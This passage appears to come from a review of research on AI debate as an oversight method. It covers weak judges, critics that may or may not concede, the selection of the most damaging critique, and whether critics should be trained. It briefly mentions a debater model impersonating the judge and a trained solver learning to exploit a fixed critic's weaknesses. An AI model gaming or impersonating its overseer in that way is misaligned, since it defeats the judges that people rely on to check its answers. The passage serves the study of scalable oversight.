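Further tests fit this explanation. Replacing the 35-billion-parameter judge with one as large as the debaters reduced the benefit of debate from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the larger judge was better at evaluating solutions without a critic. A simpler prompt also made the original judge better at this, and halved the benefit to 7.3 points. In the successful pairings, removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. Adding a second consultant with its own solution made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered the smaller pair's score by 5.6 points.

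People may use criticism better than small models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested both as judges of debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries, and recorded the judges' beliefs beforehand so that prior knowledge wouldn't count as a benefit of debate. The weaker judges' failures in Elasky and colleagues' experiments therefore don't show that human judges would fail.

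These results don't support rewarding critics for opposition alone. The judge can learn from which side a critic chooses only if the critic is free to agree; if it always opposes, the judge has to work out whether each objection is sound. However, the critics in this experiment had no reward, so their choices reflected their assessments. Training would need a payoff that kept those choices informative. Elasky and colleagues also didn't test a critic that always opposed, so they could not measure how much of the benefit would remain with such a critic.

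### Choosing the most damaging critique

Gould and colleagues came closer to the effects of training by having models write many arguments and keeping those that did best with the judge. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Qwen3.6-35B, acting as the judge, estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The researchers imitated a trained proposer by keeping the highest-scoring of several solutions, and a trained critic by keeping whichever of several critiques left the solution with the lowest score.

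This took about 52,500 model responses and $500 per question, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions, drawn from programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critique prevented this, but choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no further difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks.

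The experiment compared ordinary opposing critics with more persuasive ones, and all of them were instructed never to concede, so its results don't show that opposition is unnecessary. Adding debate improved results on programming and puzzles more than giving the proposer more room to think, so the debates' extra length doesn't explain those gains. On formal proofs, the extra thinking helped more than debate.

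A follow-up analysis posted in the comments found that extra critiques helped mainly when the judge's scores were averaged. Suppose the judge sees three critiques of each solution, and after each one scores the correct solution 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 and the wrong one 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. The correct solution has the higher average, 0.6 to 0.5. If only the most damaging critique counts, the wrong solution wins, 0.3 to 0.2. Rewarding the strongest attack can therefore give a single misleading critique more influence than averaging would.

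The most damaging critique can be wrong in its details. Gould and colleagues give an example in which a program uses an incorrect formula to calculate how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a branching network. For a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives 6. One critique also arrived at 6 and left the solution with a score of 0.59. Another gave the true value as 4 and reduced the score to 0, which Gould and colleagues present as a successful counterexample. The correct value is 5: one step reaches the first neighbour, and getting from there to the other takes four more on average. The second critique therefore led the judge to the right verdict with a false calculation, and a reward based on the verdict would have reinforced the false calculation too.

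Gould and colleagues consider it an open question whether to train critics. Their debaters had no private reasoning, so critics often raised several false objections before finding a real one, which could make the judge distrust them. Selecting arguments separately for each question also can't reproduce a trick that a model learns on one question and uses on the next, such as the impersonation of the judge that Kenton and colleagues observed. A fixed critic may be good enough against the best of 20 solutions but not against a solver that has had thousands of training steps to find the critic's weaknesses.
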